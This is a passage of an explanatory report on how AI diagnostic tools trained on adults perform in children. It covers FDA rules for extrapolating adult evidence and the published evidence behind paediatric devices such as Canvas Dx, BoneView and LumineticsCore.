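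The patients' average age was 15.5, so the study shows that the model works in adolescents but provides little information about small children. Thyroid models also vary in how well they transfer to children. Yang and colleagues (2023) tested one from Duke University on 139 patients aged up to 21. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, about the same as in adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% in adults. Diagnostic Imaging quotes the researchers as saying that sensitivity should take priority in children, because a small cancer has many more years to grow or spread. If they are right, the model's lower specificity is less harmful than it looks, although it would send more children with harmless nodules for biopsy.

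In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the radiotherapy tool, which outlines organs in the head and neck, and found no significant difference in its performance between adults and 26 children aged 1 to 17. With so few children, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The patient's position mattered far more than age. When patients lay face down or with the head turned, some Dice scores fell to between 0 and 0.1 in both adults and children.

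The tool probably succeeded partly because the brain reaches most of its adult size in the first few years of life, while the organs of the abdomen and pelvis keep growing into adolescence. A 2020 study by Bermudez and colleagues is consistent with this: an adult model for outlining brain regions scored 0.82 in children aged 2 to 4, above the 0.72 to 0.76 reported for adults. The adult figures come from other scans, and Laborie and colleagues do not count the study among their exceptions, but the study gives no evidence that the model did worse in children.

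Models trained on adults transfer to children less well when they have to find disease in an organ than when they have to find the organ itself. On brain scans of children aged 1 to 4 who had had a stroke, the best of three adult models scored 0.57 for outlining the damaged area, compared with 0.79 in adults. Kirscher and colleagues' models all scored above 0.90 for outlining the liver. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* (2026) reported much lower scores for an adult-trained model on hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer of early childhood. That model scored 0.55 against the experts' consensus, while a model trained on scans from 56 children scored 0.86.

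Results for pneumonia fall in between. Two models built on adult X-rays had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.82 on the Guangzhou X-rays, which came from children aged 1 to 5; the second had scored 0.95 in adults. Models trained on children's X-rays have reached 0.91 to 0.99 on the same collection.

A model built on adults can also seem to work in children when most of the children with the disease are teenagers. Lunit INSIGHT detected 98.5% of pneumothoraces in the 2022 study, its best result for any finding. In the larger 2024 study, patients in the first set with a pneumothorax were 15.7 years old on average, while those without one were 6.9. A figure for "children" therefore mostly described teenagers, and the few infants with a pneumothorax had little effect on it.

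These results suggest that an adult model is most likely to work in children when the target is large, the surrounding anatomy has nearly finished growing, and the disease looks the same as in adults. But the results are too few and too varied to predict whether an untested model will work. For example, the two thyroid models did the same task on patients of similar age, and only one performed as well as it had in adults.

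### Retraining on children's images

If a developer has children's images, the most direct remedy is to train on them. Kumar and colleagues' model, which had failed on the bladder and spleen in the youngest children, scored above 0.85 for every organ and age group once its training data included children. Chatterjee and colleagues improved scores by 47% to 66% for the adrenal glands and by 79% for the duodenum. Training a new model only on children and fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) gave similar results.

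Fine-tuning a model on children alone can make it perform worse in adults. As its weights adjust to fit children's data, they may overwrite what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When Kirscher and colleagues fine-tuned their adult model on children, its score on adults fell by 13 points out of 100 for the oesophagus and 9 for the gallbladder, and the model stopped outlining the adult prostate altogether. In Bermudez and colleagues' brain study, the score fell much less, from 0.715 to 0.698.

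Training on adults and children together avoids most of this loss. Kirscher and colleagues trained models from scratch on each kind of data and compared them on 64 scans of children and 88 of adults.

| Organ and test patients | Trained on adults | Trained on both | Trained on children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bladder, children | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Bladder, adults | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Oesophagus, children | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
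| Oesophagus, adults | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Prostate, children | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Prostate, adults | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The mixed model lost almost no performance in adults and performed nearly as well as the children's model in children. Kumar and colleagues' conference abstract also reports no significant difference between a mixed model and one trained only on children. A manufacturer could therefore sell one product for all ages, but would need to test the retrained version on adults again.

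Some gaps in performance remain after retraining. The mixed model's score for the prostate in children was only 0.57. Its score for the oesophagus fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on 50 scans of patients with a range of cancers at another hospital. A developer that retrains a model on one collection of children's scans still has to test it on children's scans from other hospitals.

The need for children's data also varies with age. In a 2023 study by Rajaraman and colleagues of models that outline the lungs on X-rays, training on adults worked about as well as training on children for patients aged 2 and over. For those under 2, a model trained on children scored 0.93, while models whose training data included adults scored between 0.64 and 0.88. These figures are rough because the test set had only 11 X-rays from children under 2, but they suggest that developers with a limited budget should collect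 images of infants first.

### Triage, heart tracings and warning scores

Laborie and colleagues found no published test, in children, of triage software built for adults. The American College of Radiology had warned in 2022 that such software could push children's urgent scans down the queue. Even with Annalise Enterprise, which never lowers a study's priority, a child's X-ray could wait behind flagged ones if the software missed a pneumothorax.

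The review also covers only imaging, while hospitals use AI to read heart tracings and to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. Children's physiology gives reason to expect similar errors in these uses. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult, so a warning score trained on adults could flag healthy babies. The right side of the heart is relatively thick at birth, so a newborn's normal tracing can resemble that of an adult whose right heart is under strain. Including age as an input does not avoid the problem if the training data contained no patients under 18, because the model had no examples of how normal values change in childhood.

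### Few children in public datasets

Many researchers develop and test models on public image datasets, which contain very few children. The team that tested models for enlarged hearts also reviewed 203 public datasets. A third omitted patients' ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. Only 6,026 of the 512,608 patients in the rest (1.2%) were children, according to Cincinnati Children's, although children make up about 22% of the US population.

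Children get fewer scans than adults, but Lauren Erdman, the study's corresponding author, argues that this cannot explain the whole gap. The shortage also varies by type of scan.

| Type of scan | Adult images per child image |
|---|---:|
| Ultrasound | 6 |
| X-ray | 128 |
| MRI | 298 |
| CT | 317 |

Ultrasound is a common first choice for children because it uses no ionising radiation. CT has the widest gap, and the nodule detectors and several of the organ-outlining models failed on CT scans.

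The best-known chest X-ray collections consist mainly of images from middle-aged and older people. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the frontal X-rays in four of them. Patients aged 40 to 65 were the largest group in CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, most patients in PadChest were over 65, and the MIMIC-CXR images came without ages.

Companies often also have private data. Lunit trained its software on 262,445 X-rays, far more than most academic groups could collect, but all of them came from adults. Public data matter more to outside researchers who want to test such products on infants. The shortage of public data on children helps explain why studies keep using the same few collections. Chatterjee, Kumar and Kirscher all used the same public archive of 359 children's CT scans, so an unusual feature of those children or their scanners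 could have affected all three sets of results.

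## When adult evidence may stand in for evidence from children

When a maker wants to include children in a device's indications, US law lets the FDA rely partly or wholly on results from adults instead of a full study in children, if the disease and the device behave in much the same way in both groups. This practice, called extrapolation, can help children whose diseases are too rare for a large study. It is harder to justify for a learned model than for a suture or a heart valve, because understanding the disease is not enough to predict how the model will respond to a child's image.

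### The similarity test in Section 515A

The rule on extrapolation is in Section 515A, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–1*. It lets the FDA use adult data to support a finding that a device is effective in children if the course of the disease and the effects of the device are both "sufficiently similar in adults and pediatric patients". The rule's heading joins these conditions with "or", but its text uses "and". Pneumothorax software could therefore fail the test even if the disease took the same course at every age, because the model might work less well on children's images.

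Congress did not define "sufficiently similar", and the word "may" leaves the decision to the FDA. The rule covers effectiveness and does not mention safety. Under the rule, the FDA can also do without a study in one paediatric age group if it can extrapolate from another.

The FDA often relies on adult data when it approves devices for children. Its annual reports to Congress, *Premarket Approval of Pediatric Uses of Devices*, show that it did so for 11 of the 20 premarket approvals with a paediatric indication in fiscal 2022, 15 of 30 in 2023 and 7 of 17 in 2024, or 33 of 67 over the three years. Only two approvals relied on data from another paediatric age band.

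Some of these extrapolations may have spanned only a small age gap, since the FDA counts patients up to 21 as paediatric. MedTech Dive reported that close to 40% of the paediatric approvals in fiscal 2017 were for patients aged 18 or older. The counts also cover premarket approval, a route that almost no AI-enabled device takes.

### When the FDA wants clinical data from children

The FDA's general paediatric guidance of 2014 applies to 510(k) submissions as well. Clinical data from children are appropriate, in the agency's view, in any of four circumstances:

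- Other evidence, such as bench tests, animal studies, published research or adult trials, cannot establish that the device is safe and effective for the paediatric use.
- Adult data cannot predict the risks to children.
- The maker has modified the design and needs paediatric data to validate the change.
- The maker needs data to develop a treatment regimen suited to the child's age.

The first two are the most relevant to software that reads scans. The third could apply if a company retrained its model or chose a new operating point for children.

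Under its "least burdensome" principle, the agency should also ask for no more evidence than it needs to decide the question. For blood pressure cuffs, it generally recommends only preclinical testing, for both adults and children. For newborns, it says clinical data from that group will likely be necessary. A maker must be ready to supply data for each age group it names or explain why it has none. To reduce the work, the FDA suggests using published studies and records of actual use, or enrolling children alongside adults in the original study.

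### The decision steps

The FDA set out its method in FDA's *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016). The method has four steps:

1. **Relevance.** The disease must occur in the children concerned, and the adult study must have measured an outcome that matters in them or that reliably predicts one. Otherwise extrapolation stops here.
2. **Similarity.** Reviewers look for differences that could matter clinically. They ask about the device's contact with the body, its characteristics (including the normal values it relies on), features unique to children such as growth, the disease, and anything else of importance.
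3. **Quality.** Reviewers ask how well the adult study was designed and whether medical practice has changed since. A randomised trial counts for more than a registry.
4. **Extent.** If there are no important differences and the adult data are good enough, they can replace a new clinical study in children (full extrapolation). If there are differences that a statistical model can account for, the maker can combine adult data with data from children (partial extrapolation). If neither is possible, the maker cannot borrow.

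The first question on the list, whether children also have the disease or condition, rarely rules out the use of adult evidence. In fiscal 2022 to 2024, the FDA approved 96 devices for adults only, and in every case it found that the disease or condition also occurs in children.

Reviewers go through the steps once for effectiveness and again for safety. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a gel that seals air leaks after lung surgery works as well on small leaks as on large ones, so adult results could establish its effectiveness in children. But children are likely to need further operations, and the gel might cause internal scarring that complicates them, so the agency wanted a separate safety study. This division is less useful for diagnostic software because its main danger is a wrong answer, such as a missed pneumothorax, which is a failure of both effectiveness and safety.

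The guidance also describes a real case involving replacement heart valves. Children outgrow a valve, which affects how long they can use it, but the FDA accepted that valve size explained the difference in effectiveness better than age did. Good adult data existed for the relevant sizes, so the agency agreed that 15 children for each size and position in the heart could be enough to show effectiveness when combined with the adult results.

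#### Devices outside the guidance

The guidance covers premarket approval, humanitarian exemptions and, unlike the draft, De Novo requests. It excludes 510(k) submissions, which account for about 97% of AI-enabled devices. Trade groups such as AdvaMed had asked the FDA to include 510(k)s, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Declines To Add 510(k)s To Pediatric Data Guidance*. The FDA refused because a 510(k) depends on equivalence to a predicate device, while Section 515A concerns reasonable assurance of effectiveness.

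Makers of excluded devices may still ask to extrapolate. In a webinar on the guidance (FDA, 2016), Vasum Peiris, the agency's chief medical officer for paediatrics, said it was "willing to consider extrapolation requests in all forms". He advised makers of 510(k) devices to consult the agency early, but they have no published procedure to follow. The FDA has issued new guidance for medicines, *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), but its page on paediatric devices still lists the 2016 document.

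### Borrowing adult results at a discount

Partial extrapolation usually relies on Bayesian statistics, in which researchers start from what they already know and update it with new data. In the simplest version, called a power prior, they give each adult patient a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, 200 adults count as much as 20 children. For sensitivity, the calculation is:

Estimate = (1 + w × adult cases detected + children's cases detected) ÷ (2 + w × adult cases + children's cases)

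Here w is the weight. The 1 and the 2 express a starting assumption that every value of sensitivity is equally likely.

Suppose that a device detected the disease in 190 of 200 sick adults (95%) and in 16 of 20 sick children (80%).

| Weight on adults | Adults count as | Estimated sensitivity in children | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 patients | 77% | 58% to 92% |
| 0.1 | 20 patients | 86% | 74% to 94% |
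| 0.5 | 100 patients | 92% | 86% to 96% |
| 1 | 200 patients | 93% | 90% to 96% |

If the maker had to show a lower limit of at least 85%, the device would fail at a weight of 0.1 and pass at 0.5, although the children's results are the same in both rows. At the higher weight, the adults outnumber the children five to one and hide a possible shortfall in the device's performance in children.

Borrowing adult data is more reasonable when results in adults and children agree. If the device had detected 19 of the 20 children's cases, giving the adult data a weight of 0.1 would have narrowed the interval from 76%–99% to 83%–98%, about as much as testing 20 more sick children would have.

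The FDA notes that a weight fixed in advance cannot change if the children's results differ from the adults'. It discusses hierarchical models at greater length, which treat each study as having its own true result and estimate how much these results vary. The more similar the adult and child results are, the more such a model borrows from the adult data. But makers often have only one adult study, which cannot show how much results vary between studies. The statistician then has to assume a figure for this variation, and that assumption can matter as much as the weight did in the table.

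A statistical model can also adjust for a measured difference between adults and children. If a program misses small lung nodules at every age, researchers can compare 5 mm nodules in adults with 5 mm nodules in children. The FDA requires enough overlap between the groups for this adjustment to work. Nodule sizes overlap, but the chest anatomy of adults and three-month-olds does not, so a model cannot adjust for that difference.

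### Two AI devices

The same steps lead to different answers for two hypothetical products. One company sells software that detects pneumothorax in adults and wants to add patients aged 16 to 21. Another sells software that flags enlarged hearts on adults' chest X-rays and wants to add children under 2. Both companies would probably use the 510(k) route, where the steps don't formally apply but would still guide their argument.

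| Question | Pneumothorax, ages 16 to 21 | Enlarged heart, under 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the condition occur at this age? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the adult study measure a relevant outcome? | Yes | Partly, because radiologists used the adult limit for heart size |
| Does the device touch the body? | No | No |
| Do normal values differ? | Little | Yes, the normal limit for heart size is higher in newborns |
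| Do the patients have unique features? | Few, such as growth plates that are still open | Yes, including a large thymus and a differently shaped chest |
| Does the disease differ? | Somewhat, because teenagers' lungs are more often healthy otherwise | Yes, because heart defects present at birth are a more common cause |
| Reasonable result | Partial extrapolation with a small test | No borrowing from adults |

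The first company has a plausible case but should still test its device in teenagers. Its adult patients may be much older than the teenagers, as they were in the main Annalise Enterprise study, and the FDA lists a large age gap as a reason to limit extrapolation. The company could start by checking its results in adults aged 22 to 30, whose images it may already have. If sensitivity were lower in them than in 65-year-olds, the case for extrapolating to teenagers would be weaker.

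The second company cannot correct for the differences statistically, because its adult data include no large thymuses and no normal hearts as wide relative to the chest as a newborn's can be. If it tried, its software might wrongly flag many children's hearts as enlarged, as Lunit INSIGHT did. The adult study could still help answer narrower questions, such as whether the software runs reliably on different X-ray machines.

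### Whether a learned model weakens the argument

Extrapolation from adults to children works best when engineers understand why a device works. The FDA justifies it partly because a device's mechanism is often well understood and fairly localised. A suture holds a child's wound closed for the same physical reason as an adult's, and a bench test can measure its strength. None of the worked examples in the FDA's 2016 guidance involves software.

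A learned model has no comparable mechanism from which to predict its behaviour. Its developers know how it performed on images like those in its training data, but they cannot use the biology of a disease to predict how it will score different images. A doctor might establish that a thyroid cancer looks the same at 15 and at 45, but something else in the younger patient's scan could still change the model's score. The first condition of the statutory test would then be met, but whether the second was met would remain unknown.

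The two thyroid models described earlier support this objection, because only one of them performed as well in young patients as in adults. A reviewer could not have predicted which one from the similarity of the disease in the two groups. The lung nodule programs give a stronger reason for caution, because the one with the better adult result did worse in children.

The objection is strong against full extrapolation, in which the maker collects no new clinical data from children. It is weaker against partial extrapolation, because software is unusually easy to test. Testing how a heart valve performs in a child requires implanting it, whereas an imaging model can run on hundreds of old X-rays in an afternoon without affecting any patient. Experts still have to find and label the images.

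Even a small test would catch large failures. For example, a company could run its model on stored X-rays from 30 children with the disease and abandon extrapolation from adult evidence if the model misses the disease in more than three of them.

| True sensitivity in children | Chance of passing the test |
|---:|---:|
| 95% | 94% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 70% | Under 1% |

A model that works as well in children as in adults would usually pass the test. One that had lost 25 percentage points would almost never pass, but one that had lost 10 points would pass about a third of the time. Many of the losses Laborie and colleagues reviewed were large enough for a test of this size to detect.

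Testing for false alarms is even easier because it doesn't require images from sick children. Running a model on a hundred normal infant chest X-rays would soon show whether it mistakes the thymus for disease.

A maker of imaging software that has access to such images therefore has little excuse for relying on adult data alone. The FDA has a similar preference. FDAnews' *Guidance on Pediatric Extrapolation Applies to New and Existing Devices* reports that O'Callaghan, a speaker at a webinar on the draft guidance, said partial extrapolation was preferable to full extrapolation.

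A small test in children also has to cover each age group in the device's indication. Thirty X-rays from teenagers cannot support an indication for infants, and data from newborns may not apply to older babies. When a caller to the FDA's 2016 webinar asked about extrapolating from newborns to infants, Peiris said the agency would decide case by case and noted that a baby born at 30 weeks may have very different physiology from one born at 40.

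### What limits new studies in children

When adult data and stored images are not enough, a manufacturer may need a prospective study, which enrols children and then follows them. Such studies must meet rules that do not apply to research on adults.

#### Permission and assent

A child below the local age of consent cannot legally consent to take part in research. Under the rules that the FDA summarises in its 2014 guidance, a parent or guardian gives permission, and a child capable of it gives assent, meaning active agreement. Silence does not count. An institutional review board, an ethics committee that oversees research at a hospital or university, checks that researchers have made proper arrangements for permission and assent.

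These requirements slow enrolment and can affect who takes part. Parents of a newborn in intensive care may have only hours to decide, while worrying about whether their baby will survive. If the families of the sickest children refuse most often, the study will include too few severe cases.

#### Limits on risk

US rules sort research on children into four categories:

| Risk and benefit | Condition |
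|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | A review board can approve it |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The expected benefit must justify the risk |
| More than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The risk can be only slightly above minimal, and the study must be likely to yield knowledge about the child's condition |
| Research that fits none of these but addresses a serious problem in children's health | The FDA itself must agree, after consulting experts |

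Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than a child faces in daily life or in a routine examination. A study in which software analyses X-rays that doctors have already ordered, without showing them the results, would often meet this standard. It might not if doctors acted on the results, since a false alarm could lead to a CT scan or a needle in the chest.

The EU's device Regulation is stricter in one respect. Article 65 allows a clinical investigation in minors only if there are scientific grounds for expecting a direct benefit to the child that outweighs the risks and burdens. The investigation must also either concern a condition found only in minors or be essential for confirming results from adults or other research. The investigator must respect a refusal by a child who can form an opinion. Software that runs silently gives the child no direct benefit, so a study that easily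 fits the first US category could be hard to justify as a clinical investigation in the EU.

#### Radiation, rare diseases and money

Extra scans expose children to more radiation. A chest X-ray gives roughly the same dose as a few days of natural background radiation, while a chest CT can give the equivalent of many months. Children are more sensitive to radiation than adults and have more years in which a cancer could develop. A study can avoid this risk by using only scans that children need for their care, but then it has to wait for enough of them to fall ill.

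For a rare disease, that wait can be longer than the product's lifetime. The FDA describes potential paediatric study populations as small and widely scattered, so a maker may have to work with many hospitals, each contributing only a few patients. Adult evidence is therefore most valuable for rare diseases, but these are also the diseases for which its relevance to children is hardest to check. The FDA treats poor knowledge of a disease in children as a possible reason not to extrapolate at all.

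Insurance can be another obstacle. A caller to the 2016 webinar said that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered children's chemotherapy trials in every state but excluded device trials in most. The FDA's speaker did not confirm or dispute this.

#### Studies of existing records

A retrospective study uses scans and records that already exist, so it exposes no child to an extra procedure. The main risk is to privacy. Review boards can often approve such research without requiring each family's consent, especially if the hospital removes identifying details. It is also the quickest way to study a rare disease, since a hospital may have twenty years of cases in its archive.

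Researchers can use archived scans to test whether a model detects disease in children's images, but not to learn how a doctor would have reacted to its output or whether a faster alert would have helped the child. The scans also come only from children whom doctors chose to scan, and the written diagnosis may be wrong. A good retrospective study may be enough for triage software if a radiologist still reads every image. A maker that claims its software improves children's recovery would need to follow patients prospectively.

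## Evidence behind devices used in children

Public evidence on how well AI-enabled devices work in children ranges from a trial at 14 US sites to no published results. Four devices illustrate that range. Medo ARIA measures babies' hips, Canvas Dx helps doctors diagnose autism, BoneView marks fractures on X-rays, and LumineticsCore detects diabetic eye disease. Researchers have tested LumineticsCore in a randomised trial in young people, but its US indication still starts at age 22.

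### Medo ARIA: infant hips

In developmental dysplasia of the hip, a baby's hip socket is too shallow to hold the head of the thigh bone securely. Doctors often check for it with ultrasound by measuring the alpha angle, which shows how well the bony roof of the socket has formed. Under the widely used Graf classification, 60 degrees or more is normal. Medo ARIA, from Medo.ai, uses machine learning to help place the landmarks for this measurement. The clinician can move the landmarks and change the resulting classification.

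According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, Medo.ai applied for clearance of ARIA in February 2020 and received it on 11 June. ARIA is indicated for babies from birth to 12 months, and Zapotoczny and colleagues identify it as the first AI-enabled device made exclusively for children. Its predicate, QLAB, is a general program that measures distances and areas on ultrasound images but does not calculate the alpha angle or a Graf class.

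In the 510(k) summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its website, Medo.ai reports that it verified and validated the software against its specifications and the relevant standards. The summary contains no study design, number of infants, reference standard or accuracy figure. Innolitics labels the record "No clinical data", but that is its own wording, and the FDA may have seen test results that are not public. AuntMinnie's *Medo.ai gets FDA nod for hip dysplasia AI software* reported the company's claim at the time that its technology was as accurate as expert radiologists, but readers cannot check that claim against the summary.

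The missing figures matter because the hip changes quickly in the first year. An alpha angle of 55 degrees usually counts as immaturity at six weeks but as dysplasia at four months. Later in that year, the head of the thigh bone turns from cartilage to bone and blocks more of the ultrasound. The public record does not show whether Medo.ai tested ARIA on any premature babies or ten-month-olds.

The FDA had some reason to ask for less evidence for ARIA than for software that makes a diagnosis by itself. The clinician can correct a misplaced landmark, and ARIA belongs to the image-processing device type, whose special controls are only technical standards. But clinicians have to notice an error before they can correct it, and those who rarely measure babies' hips are the least likely to notice one.

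### Canvas Dx: accuracy when most children get no result

Canvas Dx, from the California company Cognoa, has much more evidence behind it. It helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or health professional. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and the child's doctor answers a separate questionnaire. The model combines these inputs into a score from 1 to 6. The device reports "positive" if the score is above an upper threshold, "negative" if it is below a lower threshold, and no result otherwise.

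The FDA granted Cognoa's De Novo request on 2 June 2021. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, describes a prospective trial that enrolled 711 children at 14 sites. Neither the families nor the doctors knew the device's results. For the reference standard, a specialist assessed each child in person, and a second specialist reviewed a video of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided.

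*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the same trial in more detail. The first two specialists agreed on 79% of the children, so the reference standard was open to doubt for about one child in five. Only 425 children completed both the device's assessment and the specialist's, partly because the pandemic closed most of the sites.

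| Device output | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Canvas Dx gave no result for 68% of the children (95% interval 64% to 73%). The sensitivity and specificity in the FDA's summary exclude these children, and including them changes both figures greatly.

| Measure | Only children with a result | All children, counting "no result" as a failure |
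|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 98.4% (92% to 100%) | 51.6% (42% to 61%) |
| Specificity | 78.9% (68% to 88%) | 18.5% (14% to 23%) |

If Cognoa removed the no-result option, the device would correctly classify some of the 290 children who got no result, so its sensitivity could lie anywhere between 51.6% and 99.2%. Megerian and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they present the lower figures as the outcome of that change. Parents can still use those figures to judge how likely the device is to give a correct answer. In the trial, the chance was about one in two for an autistic child and less than one in five for a child without autism.

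When the device gave a result, it was correct for 81% of children who tested positive (70% to 89%) and 98% of those who tested negative (91% to 100%). All 15 children with a false positive had some other developmental or behavioural condition. The lack of a result was also slightly informative, since 20% of the children without one had autism, compared with 29% of the whole group.

Withholding an answer in difficult cases is sensible if the child then sees a specialist. But it lets a developer raise sensitivity and specificity by moving the two thresholds further apart, without improving the model. Cognoa and the FDA agreed on minimum predictive values of 65% for positive results and 85% for negative ones, and the company tuned the device to meet them. The trial had to measure how often the device gave no result, but the FDA's summary contains no upper limit for that rate.

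#### Results by age

The results in the FDA's summary pool all ages. Megerian and colleagues split them at the third birthday.

| | Under 3 years | 3 years and over |
|---|---:|---:|
| Children | 185 | 240 |
| Children with a result | 72 (39%) | 63 (26%) |
| Sensitivity among these | 98% (87% to 100%) | 100% (85% to 100%) |
| Specificity among these | 67% (47% to 83%) | 88% (74% to 96%) |

The device gave a result more often for the younger children but wrongly flagged a third of those without autism who received one. Only 56 of the 425 children were under two, and the paper does not report their accuracy separately. If they received results at the same rate as other children under three, an accuracy estimate for them would be based on about 22 children.

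A positive result was correct for 51 of 58 boys but 12 of 20 girls. Megerian and colleagues found no difference by sex because the confidence intervals overlapped, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference. The trial also excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness or known genetic conditions such as fragile X syndrome, and families who could not function in English. Cognoa warns in its instructions that results may be unreliable in children with the excluded conditions.

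The trial's no-result rate is out of date, because Cognoa adjusted the thresholds in 2023 so that more children would get a result, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. Salomon and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 children who had used the device in ordinary care, and 63% of them had received a result. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports that 92.4% of positive results and 97.6% of negative results were correct. The children in the trial and those in ordinary care all had suspected developmental delay, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the new thresholds may not explain the whole improvement. Children without a definite result now also get a rating of low, moderate or high likelihood, according to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*.

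### BoneView: from adults to children

BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, marks possible fractures with dotted boxes and more certain ones with solid boxes, the same system used in Gleamer's ChestView US. The FDA first cleared it in 2022 "for adults only", according to the record on Innolitics. In March 2023 the FDA cleared a new version for patients aged 2 to 21, again through 510(k), with the adult version as predicate. The wider indication covers 11 body areas from the collarbone to the foot. The pelvis, hip, thigh bone, ribs and spine are still cleared for adults only.

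Gleamer did not change BoneView's algorithm. The training data already included patients of all ages from birth to 109, although the summary does not give the number of children. The models in Laborie and colleagues' review, by contrast, were trained only on data from adults.

The new evidence was a test of the software alone on 2,000 stored X-ray examinations of patients aged 2 to 21, half of them with a fracture. Gleamer had not used these examinations for training or for setting the operating points. The average age was 11.5 years with a standard deviation of 4.7, so most patients were probably between about 7 and 16. The summary omits the number of patients in each age band and how Gleamer established the reference standard for these images.

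| Operating point | Measure | Adults | Ages 2 to 21 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any box | Sensitivity | 92.8% | 90.9% | −1.9 (−3.9 to 0.1) |
| Any box | Specificity | 81.1% | 82.1% | 1.0 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| Solid box | Sensitivity | 84.1% | 79.2% | −4.9 (−7.9 to −2.1) |
| Solid box | Specificity | 93.2% | 96.5% | 3.3 (1.9 to 4.6) |

Gleamer describes performance in the two groups as similar, which is fair for the dotted and solid boxes together. For solid boxes alone, sensitivity was clearly lower and specificity clearly higher in the younger patients. A model that gave children slightly lower scores than adults would produce this pattern, although a different mix of body parts or fractures could also contribute.

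Gleamer reported results for each body area, and some of the differences there are much larger.

| Body area | Young patients' examinations with a fracture | Any box | Solid box | Solid box, adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ankle | 88 | 85% (76% to 92%) | 65% (54% to 75%) | 90% |
| Elbow | 96 | 91% (83% to 96%) | 63% (52% to 72%) | 53% |
| Knee | 43 | 84% (69% to 93%) | 47% (31% to 62%) | 80% |
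| Wrist | 141 | 96% (92% to 99%) | 90% (84% to 95%) | 93% |

A doctor who learned from adult patients to rely on solid boxes would therefore miss more than half of the knee fractures in this age group, although most of them did get a dotted box. Only 24 upper arm examinations with a fracture and 12 without were included, too few to say much about accuracy there.

#### The adult study that Gleamer reused

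Gleamer relied on the reader study from the adult application rather than running a new study of doctors using the software. In that study, 24 clinicians read 480 cases with and without BoneView, and three US board-certified radiologists set the reference standard. With the software, the clinicians' sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% and their specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%. The patients were aged 21 to 93, with an average age of 59. Gleamer argued that these results also apply to children because the algorithm is the same.

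In practice, this was partial extrapolation, because Gleamer supplied new data on the model's accuracy but relied on adult data for its effect on doctors. The adult data are the weaker evidence. A child's X-ray contains growth plates that an inexperienced reader can mistake for fractures, so a box drawn in error might mislead a doctor more easily than it would on an adult's image. The software could equally help an inexperienced doctor more than the adult study suggests. Gleamer did not test either possibility in its application.

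A separate study of 300 young patients supports the accuracy figure, with a sensitivity of 91.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Gleamer's BoneView Gains FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Pediatric Fracture Detection*. Another French company, AZmed, later extended its fracture software, Rayvolve, from adults to children in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears AZmed's Rayvolve for pediatric x-rays* reported that a study of 3,000 children's X-rays, which found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 86%, played a key role in its FDA clearance for children.

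The new indication applies only from age 2, and the test did not cover infants either. Doctors X-raying an infant for suspected abuse pay particular attention to the ribs, which BoneView is permitted to analyse only in adults.

### LumineticsCore: a trial without a new indication

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, looks for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. It is autonomous, meaning it gives a result without a doctor reading the images. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in April 2018, after a trial of 900 adults in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

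Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, on the company's US website, still limits the device to adults aged 22 or older. Yet young people with diabetes also need regular eye examinations, and many miss them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a trial at two sites of a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore that tested whether the device could help.

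The researchers randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 (average age 15) to two groups. One group had the AI examination during their clinic visit. The other group received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the examination mattered, and had six months to see the specialist. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination (95% interval 96% to 100%), compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group, or 22% (14% to 32%).

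Some of this difference follows from the design, because patients in the AI group were examined as soon as they enrolled. But immediate examination is also the device's practical advantage, so the comparison is a fair test of whether more young people get examined. Of the 25 patients whom the device flagged, 16 (64%) then saw an eye specialist, which Wolf and colleagues compare with the 22% in the referral group. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the flagged patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the others had only heard that they were due for a check.

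#### What the trial shows about accuracy

ACCESS was not mainly a test of accuracy, but a retina specialist also read every image as a precaution because the device had no authorisation for this age group. Against the specialist's readings, the device had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. These figures imply that 10 of the 81 patients had the disease and that 15 of the 25 flags were false alarms. With only 10 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 69% to 100%. The specialist read the same photographs as the device, so both would have missed any disease outside the frame.

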